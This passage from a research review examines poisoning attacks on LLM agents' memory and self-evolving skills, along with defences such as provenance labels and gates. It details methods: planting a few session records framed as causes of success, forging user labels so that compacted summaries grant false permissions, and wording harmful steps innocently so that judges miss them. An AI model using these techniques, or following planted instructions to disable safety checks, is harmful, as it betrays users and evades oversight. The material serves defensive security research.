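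The model also assumes that paraphrasing always makes hostile text look harmless to the gate, but real paraphrases sometimes fail. The theorem therefore shows that a content check can't give a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a good check would work.

Because the model has only three slots, Louck extended the sufficiency result with an inductive argument. The checker started from every state that satisfies the security condition and some bookkeeping requirements, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that the condition and requirements still hold after any single step. Louck then argued by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. There is not yet a computer-checked proof for systems of any size. Louck also checked the monitor's actual code exhaustively over 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming parties.

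The inductive argument is short because, as Louck acknowledges, the gate allows an action exactly when the security condition would permit it. It remains to verify that no other step, such as storing or paraphrasing, can change a label. This is useful to know, but it is far from a proof that an agent with such a monitor is safe.

### The benchmark over eight models

Louck then built a benchmark with tasks from twelve fields, including finance, payroll and healthcare, and ran it on eight models from six companies. They included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, all older than today's leading models. The main comparison covered direct attacks, in which the poison reaches memory unaltered, and the three laundering routes, with 24 runs per model for each.

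| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Laundering succeeds | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The figures for the weaker defences are poor evidence of how well such products might work, because Louck represented each defence by a fixed rule and the percentages mostly reflect how often the models proposed the attacker's action. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 74% of the time through the agent's summary, 68% through a trusted tool and 61% through manufactured agreement, an average of 68%. Content scoring has the same average because its rule let every laundered item through. Lineage tracking's average is 47%, which is the result if it blocks all the manufactured agreement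 and nothing else. Flow control within one session fails against all three attacks because its rule treats stored memory as clean, while the test uses poisoned memory.

Louck anticipated the objection that the content check was too weak and tested a stronger one. A language model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the system blocked anything at or above a threshold. The test used three models, 81 laundering attempts and 27 legitimate actions.

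| Blocking threshold | Attacks let through (of 81) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 18 |
| 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 50 | 18 | 3 |
| 75 | 21 | 0 |
| 100 | 45 | 0 |

No threshold stops every attack while allowing every legitimate action, which supports the theorem's main point. But at a threshold of 75, the judge let through about 26% of attacks, far fewer than the 68% in the main comparison, and blocked no legitimate actions. A company with only a content judge would be wrong to switch it off because of the 68% figure.

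A stricter lineage tracker, which refuses items with unclear histories, also did better against attacks through summaries, cutting their success rate from 78% to 0%. But 74% of attacks through the trusted tool still succeeded, and the tracker blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear. Louck concedes that a tracker whose tokens carried the true origin through each step would also block attacks through the tool, and counts such a tracker as a version of the proposed defence. The claim that lineage tracking fails therefore applies only to trackers that lose the true origin along the way.

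### Limits of the zero

The 0% for origin-bound labels follows from the rule. The monitor refuses any consequential action whose value came from unconfirmed untrusted memory, and the attackers in the main comparison never control a trusted principal. Louck calls the result structural. The runs confirm that the code follows the rule and that the rule doesn't block the confirmed legitimate actions. They can't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who gets around the labels.

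Louck also wrote the scenarios and the rules for the rival defences. The best response to concerns about possible bias is a further test using four memory attacks published by other researchers. These succeeded in 38.2% of attempts against undefended agents and in none of 1,152 attempts against agents protected by the labels. But Louck reproduced the attacks inside the same test program, where the monitor correctly marked the poisoned content as untrusted when it arrived.

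All the guarantees depend on that marking. Louck assumes that the monitor can tell from an authenticated channel whether material came from the user, a trusted tool or somewhere else. This assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant with a few well-defined inputs, but harder to meet in a shared system such as SkillClaw, whose published session format has no field for the user. If an attacker took over a trusted tool, its poisoned output would also be marked as trusted.

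The monitor must also determine whether an untrusted memory supplied the value. That is easy when the account number is a separate field in a payment request and the test program knows which memories contain it. In an ordinary deployment, the agent might assemble the number from fragments in several notes, a case Louck leaves to later work. One supporting study relied on text matching instead, which a determined attacker could evade.

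A trial with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, gives better evidence that labels are practical. The monitor kept origins in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't alter. Across six models, attacks succeeded in half of the undefended episodes and in none with the monitor. The defended and undefended versions carried out the same 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

"Full legitimate use" in the main table covers only actions that two trusted principals confirmed. A genuine payment detail from an outside source always needed the user's approval if it lacked this confirmation. Louck treats this as correct behaviour, as a bank's fraud department would, but did not measure how often real tasks lack two independent confirmations.

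For self-written skills, the monitor's largest omission is that it checks actions but not answers. Poisoned memories continued to slant the agents' answers under every defence, and Louck does not include preventing this in the goal. A planted lesson might tell an agent to recommend one supplier, or to skip a check on its own work, without supplying a payee or an address for the monitor to examine.

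### When nobody is attacking

Chen, Feng and colleagues use a broader idea, safety attribute laundering, in which an item loses information about its source, contributor or derivation and then appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. This can happen even when the item is true and no attacker is involved. In one of their examples, a user asks for short answers in a particular project, and a summary omits the project, so the preference appears to apply to everything. In another, a planning agent tells a second agent that a customer may prefer e-mail and asks it to verify this before sending anything. If the message arrives as "send email to the customer", the second agent receives an order instead of a tentative observation.

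Origin labels wouldn't reveal the change in the first example. The user made the request, so the original and the summary both deserve a trusted label, but they differ in how widely the request applies. Louck's monitor stores a scope with each memory, but its decision rule doesn't use it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues propose four conditions for a safe promotion. Someone or something must have authorised the new role, the item's restrictions must still hold in the new setting, the system must have kept any contrary evidence, and the new item must still be traceable to its source. These conditions cover more than a three-level label does, but they are harder to enforce because no simple monitor can judge whether a restriction "still holds" for a lesson about spreadsheets.

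### Inheriting the tags of every source

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, keep more information than a single label. Each piece of content receives a tag that records the channel it arrived through, who sent it and from which device. A derived item inherits the tags of everything that went into it:

$$\Pi(f(b_1,\ldots,b_n)) = \bigcup_i \big(\tau(b_i) \cup \Pi(b_i)\big)$$

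Here $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the inputs, $\tau(b_i)$ is the set of tags an input received on arrival, and $\Pi(b_i)$ is the set it inherited. This is Denning's rule with sets of sources as the labels. A consequential action may go ahead if the owner trusts every tag behind it or has given one-time approval for that exact action.

Maloyan and Namiot differ most from Louck in what they count as influencing an action. Louck looks for untrusted memories that supplied the particular value. Maloyan and Namiot count everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began, including the text the model itself wrote to request the action. This avoids having to find out which memory the model used, but it also means that one untrusted e-mail early in a session counts as an influence on every consequential action that follows, including unrelated ones.

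Maloyan and Namiot's main example involves OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer. An attacker e-mails a tip that describes a daily health check and includes a web address, and the assistant saves a summary. Days later the owner asks for the health check from that e-mail, and the assistant creates a scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address. In a small test, they gave one unnamed model the saved note inside markers for untrusted content, along with OpenClaw's security warning. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials.

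The owner had asked for the job, so the model had some reason to comply, and one scenario isn't enough to estimate a general rate. The probe still supports placing the check outside the model, where a persuasive note can't influence it. Under the tag rule, the note keeps the e-mail sender's tag, and the gate blocks the job until the owner approves it.

Maloyan and Namiot also give a theorem that every action the gate allows meets their condition, provided seven assumptions hold. Every read and write must pass through one of ten checkpoints, only the program that receives incoming material may write tags, and the system must refuse an action when it can't list everything that influenced that action. Approvals must reach the system through a separate channel that the model can't write to. The other three are that approvals are authentic, that each works only once, and that the code identifying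 an action can't also match a different action. Their prototype covers five of the ten checkpoints and blocks the health-check attack in a test. They have not yet measured how much useful work the gate would interrupt.

### The cost of distrusting everything derived

Biba recognised this drawback in 1977. In his MITRE report, he called the low-water mark policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program that reads one low-integrity file may lose the ability to change the files it needs, and only a restart restores its level. He also considered a version in which the levels of files can fall as well as those of programs. He judged it unsuitable for a computer system because careless use would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level anyone had read.

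An agent that learns from experience is likely to fall to a low trust level quickly. Louck classes another user's message as untrusted outside content, so any skill drawn from SkillClaw's shared pool of sessions would get the lowest label. Maloyan and Namiot treat the text of a loaded skill as an influence on every later action. The owner would have to approve loading the skill, and then each payment, message or file change for the rest of the session. Someone who receives dozens of these requests a day will probably read them less carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot already warn that a malicious action may look harmless on the approval screen.

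In Louck's tests, when the monitor stopped accepting confirmations, so that information could not regain trust, attacks still failed but task success fell from 96% to 77%. That drop is a rough guide, because its size depends on the share of benchmark tasks that needed outside information, which Louck chose.

In Louck's model, independent confirmation can help a lesson regain trust only if it comes from principals that the system already trusts, such as the register and the bank. Untrusted sources add nothing, however many of them agree. SkillClaw's contributors are strangers to one another and mostly unknown to the maintainer, so a diversity gate that promoted a lesson because several of them supported it would violate the model's rule. The content-scoring rule in the benchmark included a crude version of such a gate, which accepted any value that two or more memories asserted, and it stopped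 none of the manufactured agreement.

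## Experiments that poison the experience a skill is learned from

Louck's benchmark began with the poison already in the agent's memory. Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested an earlier step, in which an evolver reads a pool of sessions, a few of them from an attacker, and decides what to write into a skill. They named the attack PoisonedEvolution and completed 600 trials on each of two systems, SkillClaw and Trace2Skill.

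### The attacker's powers

The attacker is an outside contributor who can read the published skill and add a few trajectories, but can't see the filters or the evolver's prompt and doesn't need to know how large the pool is. The poisoning ratio is $\rho = k/n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories in the pool and $k$ is the number the attacker added.

The attack works only if three conditions hold:

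1. Inclusion: the planted records get past any filter and reach the evolver.
2. Attribution: the evolver credits the planted behaviour as a reusable lesson and doesn't dismiss it as noise, a one-off event or unsafe advice.
3. Realisation: the behaviour survives summarising and merging, and appears in the finished skill.

Chen and colleagues consider attribution the distinctive obstacle. A document planted for an agent's search tool reaches the model as soon as the tool returns it, but a planted trajectory changes a skill only if the evolver draws a lesson from it. The trials mostly tested attribution and realisation, because the researchers submitted the planted records through each system's normal intake and switched off SkillClaw's optional check on session quality.

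### Harmless markers and the skill embedding rate

The researchers chose four behaviours that an attacker might want: sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, installing software from a place the attacker controls, and turning off safety checks. To avoid real damage, they tied each one to an inert marker, such as a dummy web address or a temporary folder. They examined only the text of the resulting skill, and no agent carried out the instructions.

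For each behaviour they wrote a detection rule in advance. The rule looked at the text that the evolver had added, so anything already in the old skill didn't count. A trial was a success only if the new text contained both the unwanted operation and its marker or setting. The skill embedding rate is the share of successes:

$$\text{SER} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} I_r(b)$$

Here $R$ is the set of completed trials, and $I_r(b)$ is 1 if the skill from trial $r$ newly contains behaviour $b$ and 0 otherwise.

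This rate measures how often an attacker gets an instruction into a skill, not how much harm follows. Even when the instruction is in the skill, an agent might never get a task that calls for it, or a security program might block the action when the agent attempts it.

### Results on SkillClaw

Chen and colleagues built a realistic pool of SkillClaw sessions by running an agent with the standard spreadsheet skill on 100 benchmark tasks and converting the 300 resulting logs. Each trial combined 27 clean sessions with 3 planted ones and ran one learning cycle with SkillClaw's own prompts. They tested six models as the evolver, with 25 trials for each behaviour.

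| Evolver | Data sent out | Files deleted | Software source changed | Safety checks off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 70/100 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 87/100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 | 94/100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 21 | 25 | 24 | 95/100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100/100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100/100 |

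Overall, the evolvers wrote the planted behaviour into the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). GPT-5.4 resisted best, mainly because it usually left out the changed software source, which an evolver can easily treat as set-up advice unrelated to spreadsheets. But it told agents to turn off safety checks in 24 of 25 trials, so resisting one behaviour did not mean it would resist the others.

In those trials, the evolvers revised an existing skill. When four of the evolvers created a skill from scratch, they included the planted behaviour in 490 of 600 trials (81.7%). The two sets of trials used different groups of models, so the lower figure doesn't show that creating a skill is safer than revising one.

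### Why three records are enough

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted records and the size of the pool, using one evolver that had proved easy to poison.

| Planted records | Pool size | Poisoning ratio | Trials with the behaviour in the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3.3% | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 10% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 3% | 22 of 25 |
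| 1 | 100 | 1% | 0 of 5 |

The number of matching records mattered far more than their percentage. The attack succeeded 5 times with one record in a pool of 30 and 22 times with three records in a pool of 100, although the two shares are almost the same.

Repetition has this effect because the designers of these systems rely on it. Ma and colleagues pool sessions across SkillClaw's users because, they argue, one person rarely provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a personal quirk. Ni and colleagues have Trace2Skill's merging model treat an edit that recurs across separate patches as evidence about the task itself.

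Treating repetition as evidence is sound if nobody is trying to deceive the system, since an accident is unlikely to happen the same way three times. But the patches are independent only in that separate analysts write them. Three analysts working separately will still reach the same conclusion from three records that one person supplied. Developers can't remove this weakness by ignoring repetition, because the system would then have much less evidence for telling a lesson from an accident.

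Clean records probably do little to dilute the attack because they don't contradict it. Ninety-seven clean spreadsheet sessions contain no evidence for or against an unfamiliar extra step. The evolver looks for patterns rather than following the majority, and three matching records form a pattern even among many clean ones.

A defence that limits each contributor to a percentage of the pool would therefore weaken as the system grew. A limit of 3% allows 3 records in a pool of 100 and 30 in a pool of 1,000. SkillClaw also groups sessions by skill, so an attacker competes only with people who used the same skill that day, and could pick a skill that few people use.

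Researchers have seen a similar pattern when poisoning models themselves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that during fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters, whereas an evolver only reads text, so this parallel doesn't confirm the pattern for evolvers.

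The evidence on skills is also narrower. It comes from one evolver, with at most 25 trials at each setting and never more than 100 records in the pool. The result for one record in 100 means very little, because all five trials would fail about a third of the time even if a single record succeeded one time in five at every pool size.

### Credit for a good outcome

Three records weren't always enough. Chen and colleagues kept the count at three and changed how the records presented the behaviour. It reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials when it appeared at one point with no link to the result, in 11 when they scattered parts of it across the records without a clear purpose, and in all 25 when the records made it look like the reason the task succeeded.

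SkillClaw's caution therefore filters out clumsy attempts. But the evolver judges cause and effect by reading a record of what happened. The spreadsheets in the planted records would have come out just as well without the extra step, but nothing in these trials reran the tasks without it to check.

In another comparison, the researchers varied the form of a single behaviour. A general instruction reached the skill in 18 of 25 trials, one fitted to the details of spreadsheet work reached it in all 25, and one in a side message never reached it. The versions differed in both wording and place in the record, so the trials can't separate the two effects.

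### When the system learns from failures

The planted behaviour reached SkillClaw's evolver in records of successful tasks, which Chen and colleagues call success-routed records. Trace2Skill's error analyst examines failed tasks to find what went wrong, so a failure-routed attack has to make the absence of the behaviour the attacker wants look like the cause. In each Trace2Skill trial, the researchers mixed three planted failures with 27 genuine ones.

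The behaviour reached the skill in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5%, and the results differed greatly between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent out | 91.3% | 67.3% |
| Files deleted | 92.7% | 82.7% |
| Software source changed | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Safety checks off | 97.3% | 18.7% |

Turning off safety checks was the easiest behaviour to plant in SkillClaw and by far the hardest in Trace2Skill. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how each system learns from experience. In SkillClaw, a summary of a successful session can present a skipped check as a normal part of the workflow. In Trace2Skill, an analyst examines a failure to find what the agent lacked, and few spreadsheet tasks fail because a safety check was on. Switching to a different software source is easier to mistake for a fix than turning off a check.

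Trace2Skill's separate analysts and staged merging may well make it harder to poison in general, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the safety-check result accounts for much of the gap. Without that behaviour, the rates are 88.9% for SkillClaw and 75.8% for Trace2Skill. The two sets of trials also used different mixtures of evolvers and starting skills, so even this smaller gap is only a rough estimate.

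### What the trials leave out

The trials stopped after one learning cycle, so they didn't test whether later sessions would weaken or reinforce the planted instruction. The main experiments also covered only one spreadsheet skill.

The researchers had switched off SkillClaw's optional verifier, which tests a revised skill before publication. In Ma and colleagues' six-day trial, the nightly test rejected 13 of the 19 proposals that contained new skill text. A poisoned revision would have to pass the same test, so the 91% figure probably overstates how often the instruction would reach users of a system with this test.

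However, the verifier checks usefulness, and a poisoned skill can be useful. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, an agent fully solved 20.0% with a poisoned skill and 18.0% with no skill. This is weak evidence that the skill would pass, because the verifier would compare it with the skill already in use, and because the trajectories came from the same 100 tasks.

Chen and colleagues wrote the planted records themselves by adapting genuine logs. If a service records its users' sessions on its own machines, an attacker may have to get the agent to produce a suitable record. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) tested this weaker attacker, who can only submit tasks and read the replies, so the victim's own agent generates every trajectory.

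The attacker in this study tries to plant a backdoor, a rule that makes the agent perform an extra action only when a certain marker appears in a task. The extra actions were harmless, such as writing a code into a spreadsheet cell, but the agents really performed them. Luo and colleagues covered question answering, office documents and spreadsheets. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent both finished the task correctly and performed the extra action.

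With 20 poisoned records in a batch of 40, the attack succeeded in 51.1% of test tasks on Trace2Skill and 45.6% on SkillOpt, which chooses among revisions of a skill by testing them on held-out tasks. Putting the rule directly into the skill produced a rate of 51.7%, so an attacker who could only submit tasks did nearly as well as one who could edit the file. The agents often failed the underlying tasks, which lowered all these rates. When they completed a marked task correctly, they performed the extra action about 98% of the time with Trace2Skill and 91% with SkillOpt.

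In further tests on SkillOpt, five poisoned records in 40 were enough for a 39.4% attack success rate. After the attack, Luo and colleagues updated the skill up to five more times with clean records, and the rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%. Clean updates don't seem to remove a planted rule when nothing in them conflicts with it. Stronger models were generally no safer, and the success rate with GPT-5.5 was about 70% on both systems.

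### Poisoning with true successes

The planted records in these studies contain something an alert reader could object to. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for an attack that works without such content. Their attacker chooses from tasks that an agent really completed and a checker really approved, and can attach comments to the chosen records. The attacker can't alter what the agent did, its output or the checker's verdict.

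The harm comes from a shortcut that works in some cases and fails in others. Suppose an agent has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge and the lawyer smiled" implies that the lawyer smiled, and the agent could get this right by noticing that the first sentence contains the words "the lawyer smiled". The same shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The judge near the lawyer smiled". If the shortcut works in every example the agent has seen, the resulting skill may include it without its limits.

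Zhang and colleagues state the attacker's goal as

$$p^* \in \text{Beh}(\hat{s}_A) \quad\wedge\quad \hat{\Gamma}(p^*) \setminus \Gamma^* \neq \varnothing$$

Here $\hat{s}_A$ is the skill learned from the attacker's chosen records, and $\text{Beh}(\hat{s}_A)$ is the set of behaviours it teaches. $\Gamma^*$ is the set of situations where the habit $p^*$ is valid, and $\hat{\Gamma}(p^*)$ is the set where the skill leads an agent to use it. The attacker wins if the skill teaches the habit and leads an agent to use it in a situation where it isn't valid.

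They tested three kinds of task on Trace2Skill and on AutoSkill, which writes skills from a user's conversations. Their attack success rate starts from the tasks that the agent solved with a clean skill, and counts those it now gets wrong in the way the habit predicts. With 15 records, the results were:

| Task | AutoSkill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trace2Skill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoSkill, GPT-5.5 | Trace2Skill, GPT-5.5 |
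|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 73.68% | 71.05% | 34.04% | 26.60% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 17.86% | 95.71% | 52.30% | 17.24% |
| Write data-analysis code | 30.56% | 36.64% | 40.30% | 23.81% |

The paper's headline success rate of 95.71% is the highest of these results. With GPT-5.5 in the same setting, the rate was 17.24%. On the task that produced the headline figure, the rate rose with the number of records, from 23.5% with 5 to 73.5% with 10 and 95.71% with 15.

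This attacker is in some ways more powerful than an ordinary SkillClaw user, because the skill appears to come entirely from the 15 chosen records, while the attacker in the SkillClaw trials supplied 3 of 30. On the sentence-inference task with AutoSkill, the attack cut the agent's accuracy from 94% to 24%, but accuracy was 96% when the records showed true successes without comments crediting the habit for them. A system that strips out contributors' commentary might therefore stop much of the attack. The test questions also overstate everyday damage, because the shortcut misleads on every sentence-inference question used.

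Zhang and colleagues also tried to reproduce PoisonedEvolution, with puzzling results. In a pilot study, all nine attempts on Trace2Skill and all nine on AutoSkill failed to plant the attack's complete behaviour, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of its cases. If the true success rate on Trace2Skill were the 61.5% that Chen and colleagues measured, nine independent attempts would all fail only about once in 5,000 tries. Yet in the main experiment, the same attack reached 93.55% on one task with Trace2Skill.

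A likely explanation is that the main experiment adapted every attack to plant the same innocent-looking habit, while the pilot used openly harmful behaviour that the analysts recognised. If so, whether a planted instruction is accepted depends heavily on how suspicious it looks to the model reading it, and the 61.5% may not apply to other models and settings.

### Asking the agent to remember

An attacker can also ask for a harmful skill openly. In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents scripted conversations that presented harmful help as a success worth saving for future use. Their 800 scenarios covered eight categories, including cybercrime, privacy violations and physical harm. An attack counted as successful if, in a new session with no memory of the conversation, the agent retrieved a stored skill and a judge model found the intended harmful behaviour in its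 reply.

The main tests used AutoSkill with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, and allowed up to four attempts per scenario. The headline success rates are 43.5% for creating a harmful skill, 54.6% for making it worse and 49.9% for getting the agent to treat it as standard practice. All three come from the longest version of the attack, which pursued these aims in turn. A simpler version that only tried to create a skill succeeded in 18.8% of scenarios after one attempt and 51.6% after four.

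Kim and colleagues then measured the effect of the stored skills, using 800 follow-up requests that sounded harmless. Harmful replies rose from 6.5% to 19.2% with AutoSkill, from 5.5% to 32.5% with Voyager, which stores skills as program code, and from 8.8% to 15.2% with ExpeL, which stores written reflections on past tasks. ExpeL also refused 51.0% of the requests, up from 16.2%. The researchers had selected requests that resembled the stored skills, so ordinary requests would probably trigger the skills less often.

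Success depended heavily on both the agent's model and the model running the attack. When GPT-4o-mini attacked an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it succeeded in fewer than 13% of scenarios for every aim. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran the attack on the same target, it succeeded in 77% to 79%. An attack that GPT-5.4 ran against itself succeeded in 20% to 26% of scenarios, and the agent then gave harmful replies to 6.5% of follow-up requests, about the same rate as the other models with no attack. GPT-5.4's resistance as a target may not fully explain these low rates, because a model trained to avoid harm may also write weaker attacks.

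Kim and colleagues tested short safety instructions that tell the agent to distrust its stored skills. The instructions cut Voyager's harmful replies from 32.5% to 5.2% but raised its refusals from 33.1% to 62.9%. The harmful skills also remained in storage, where an agent without the instructions could still use them.

Who this attack would harm depends on who shares the skills. AutoSkill keeps a separate set for each user, so an attacker who talks to their own agent corrupts only their own skills. To harm anyone else, the attacker would need a shared library or access to another person's account.

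### Comparing the numbers

The success rates in these studies measure different events, and it would be a mistake to rank the attacks by them.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Amount | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Adapted session records | 3 of 30 | The behaviour appears in the skill's text | 91.0% on SkillClaw, 61.5% on Trace2Skill |
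| Luo and colleagues | Tasks for the victim's agent | 20 of 40 | The agent finishes a marked task and performs the extra action | 45.6% on SkillOpt, 51.1% on Trace2Skill |
| Zhang and colleagues | A choice of true successes, with comments | 15, apparently all | A task the agent used to solve now fails in the expected way | 17.86% to 95.71% |
| Kim and colleagues | Scripted conversations | Up to 4 attempts | A new session retrieves the skill and shows its harmful behaviour | 43.5% to 54.6% |

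The skill embedding rate should generally be the highest, because writing an instruction down is only the first step towards an agent acting on it.

The studies also differ in how much repetition the attacker needs. SkillClaw's evolver usually ignored a single planted record, but one conversation was sometimes enough for AutoSkill, where an explicit request to save the behaviour took the place of repeated evidence. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that one poisoned episode made a defence that learns from attacks so strict that agents completed only 18 of 50 legitimate tasks, down from all 50. Further episodes added nothing. Three recent models ignored the planted instruction, so the defence had nothing to learn from.

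## What is lost when an agent rewrites its sources

In most of these experiments the planted behaviour reached the skill, where a reviewer might still notice it. How likely that is depends on how many of the original record's suspicious features remain visible after the evolver rewrites the record.

### From a suspicious record to an ordinary skill

Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab gave an AI judge 65 poisoned trajectories, then the skills that two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, had made from them. Each trajectory contained a harmful action with an ordinary-sounding purpose, such as sending data to an outside address as a "backup". SkillX condenses trajectories into skills, and Anything2Skill can make skills from many kinds of document.

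| What the judge read | Flagged with SkillX | Flagged with Anything2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Raw poisoned trajectories | 98.5% | 100% |
| Skills made from them | 11.4% | 44.4% |

The SkillX figures exaggerate the loss because SkillX split the 65 trajectories into 264 skills, about four each. The judge could flag a trajectory if the harmful step appeared anywhere in it, but after the split that step might be in only one of the four skills, and even a perfect judge would pass the other three. Anything2Skill made only 30 skills, from 27 of the trajectories, so splitting explains much less of its drop, and the judge still missed more than half. A simpler detector that searches for risky patterns also did worse after the rewriting, flagging 44.6% of the raw trajectories and 11.0% of the SkillX skills.

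The friendly name and description that the evolver gives a skill account for part of the gap in detection between raw records and skills. The judge flagged 36.7% of 30 SkillX skills when it read only their content, but 10.0% when it also saw their names and documentation. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 46.7% and 26.7%. A reviewer could therefore catch more by hiding the description from the judge, although the judge would still miss far more than it did in the raw records.

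Ying and colleagues also wrote 65 matching trajectories that described the same kinds of action in openly malicious words. Anything2Skill made no skills from these when it read them as documents. SkillX made skills from them, and the judge flagged 27.0%. Openly malicious attacks are therefore easier to stop at both stages, so a careful attacker would choose the harmless wording.

These rates give a rough idea of how often a content check fails, which Louck's theorem leaves open. They cover only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the skills, selected them for tasks and judged them. A better judge might not be misled by the wording.

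The judge did so well on raw trajectories that using it to screen them before the evolver reads them seems a natural defence. How useful this is would depend on how many harmless trajectories the judge also flags, and it would do little against an attack like SkillPoison, where the records show real successes and contain nothing openly harmful.

### Deleting the source records

Ying and colleagues used 25 tasks to test whether deleting a poisoned trajectory helps once an agent has made skills from it. The harmful behaviour occurred in 17 tasks when the poisoned trajectory was in the agent's context, in 10 when the agent had only the skills made from the trajectories, and in 8 after the researchers deleted the trajectories. The paper's claim that 80% of the attacks survive deletion comes from the last two figures.

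The deletion didn't touch the skills, so the drop from 10 to 8 may just be variation between runs. In this study, "triggered" means only that the system selected a skill that the pattern detector and the AI judge together classed as harmful. No agent acted against a live service. In a small further check, a model used poisoned skills to write code for four tasks, and the code for three of them contained a dangerous call.

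The skill library in another test was also far from realistic, since 305 of its 356 skills were poisoned. The system selected a harmful skill for 18 of 32 tasks that resembled the attacks and for 3 of 15 unrelated tasks. Harmful selections would probably be much less common in a library with one bad skill among hundreds of good ones.

### Summaries that lose track of who was speaking

A long session with a coding agent eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once. The agent then compacts the session, which means a model writes a summary that replaces the original in the agent's context. These summaries usually have no field for where a statement came from, so a note from a project's documentation can look the same as a request from the user.

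Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested how nine open-source coding agents handle this step. Five of them, including Cline and OpenHands, turn the conversation into one long string, with a text label before each message to show who wrote it. They don't check whether a web page or file contains the same label, so an attacker can write a page with a line that seems to come from the user. The other four, including Codex and Gemini CLI, keep the speaker in a separate field that the page's text can't change.

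Dabirsiaghi planted a forged line in which the user appeared to give standing permission to run a command, then ran each agent 15 times. The five agents with text labels recorded the permission as the user's own in 87% to 100% of summaries. The four with separate fields never did, though their summaries often kept the command and attributed it to a document.

The missing field for origin rarely caused the problem by itself. In pi, one of the vulnerable agents, the planted words became a user instruction 87% of the time when they carried the forged label and 6% of the time when they didn't. The summarising model could usually tell a document from a user as long as the program passed that information on. The loss in SkillJack happened while a model was rewriting text, but this one happens in ordinary program code, and developers can fix it by keeping the speaker in a separate field or by neutralising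 labels in outside text.

Once the false permission is in the summary, the agent treats it much like a real one. Dabirsiaghi gave fresh agents summaries containing either a forged or a genuine permission. After a short session, the agents ran the command in all five trials of each kind. After a session about ten times longer, they ran it in two of five trials of each kind, because the permission had become one detail among many. Compacting a session five times in a row didn't remove a planted claim. At every round, pi's summaries attributed the claim to the user in 67% of cases.

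Dabirsiaghi also ran the whole attack on the real pi program, with a scripted user doing normal work. The agent ran the attacker's setup script after compaction in three of six sessions with the forged line and in none of five without it. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because if the line made no difference, all three would still be sessions with the forged line about one time in eight. In one session without the line, the agent ran the script before any compaction.

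One of the successful sessions shows how a summary can reverse what happened. The agent read the setup script, found several dangers and refused to run it. The summary kept the agent's concerns, such as the unprotected download, but added that the user had now approved the script. When the user asked "ok, what's next?", the agent ran it within two seconds.

In a further experiment, however, the agent's session contained a detailed refusal before compaction, and most summaries kept it. The agents then ran the script in only one of 40 attacked trials, even though the summary usually also contained the false permission. Agents that write down why they refused something might therefore be harder to fool later.

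Dabirsiaghi compared two defences for programs that use text labels. Instructing the summarising model to beware of planted commands cut the laundering rate from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model, and from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model. A check in program code worked better, catching 77% of the laundered claims and wrongly relabelling 2% of the legitimate ones. It compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the user's actual messages, which the program still holds, and relabels whatever doesn't match.

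### Coding agents that copy harmful code

An agent can also pass on an attacker's work by imitation. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that write a new tool for each task after reading similar ones in a shared library. The study calls these tools skills, but they are programs the agent can run, unlike the written instruction files described so far.

The attacker adds a few tools to the library that look like ordinary helpers but contain harmful code. The agent uses these tools as examples when it writes its own, without ever running them, and it sometimes copies the harmful code along with the useful code. The agent chooses the new tool's name, so a list of known malicious tools doesn't include it.

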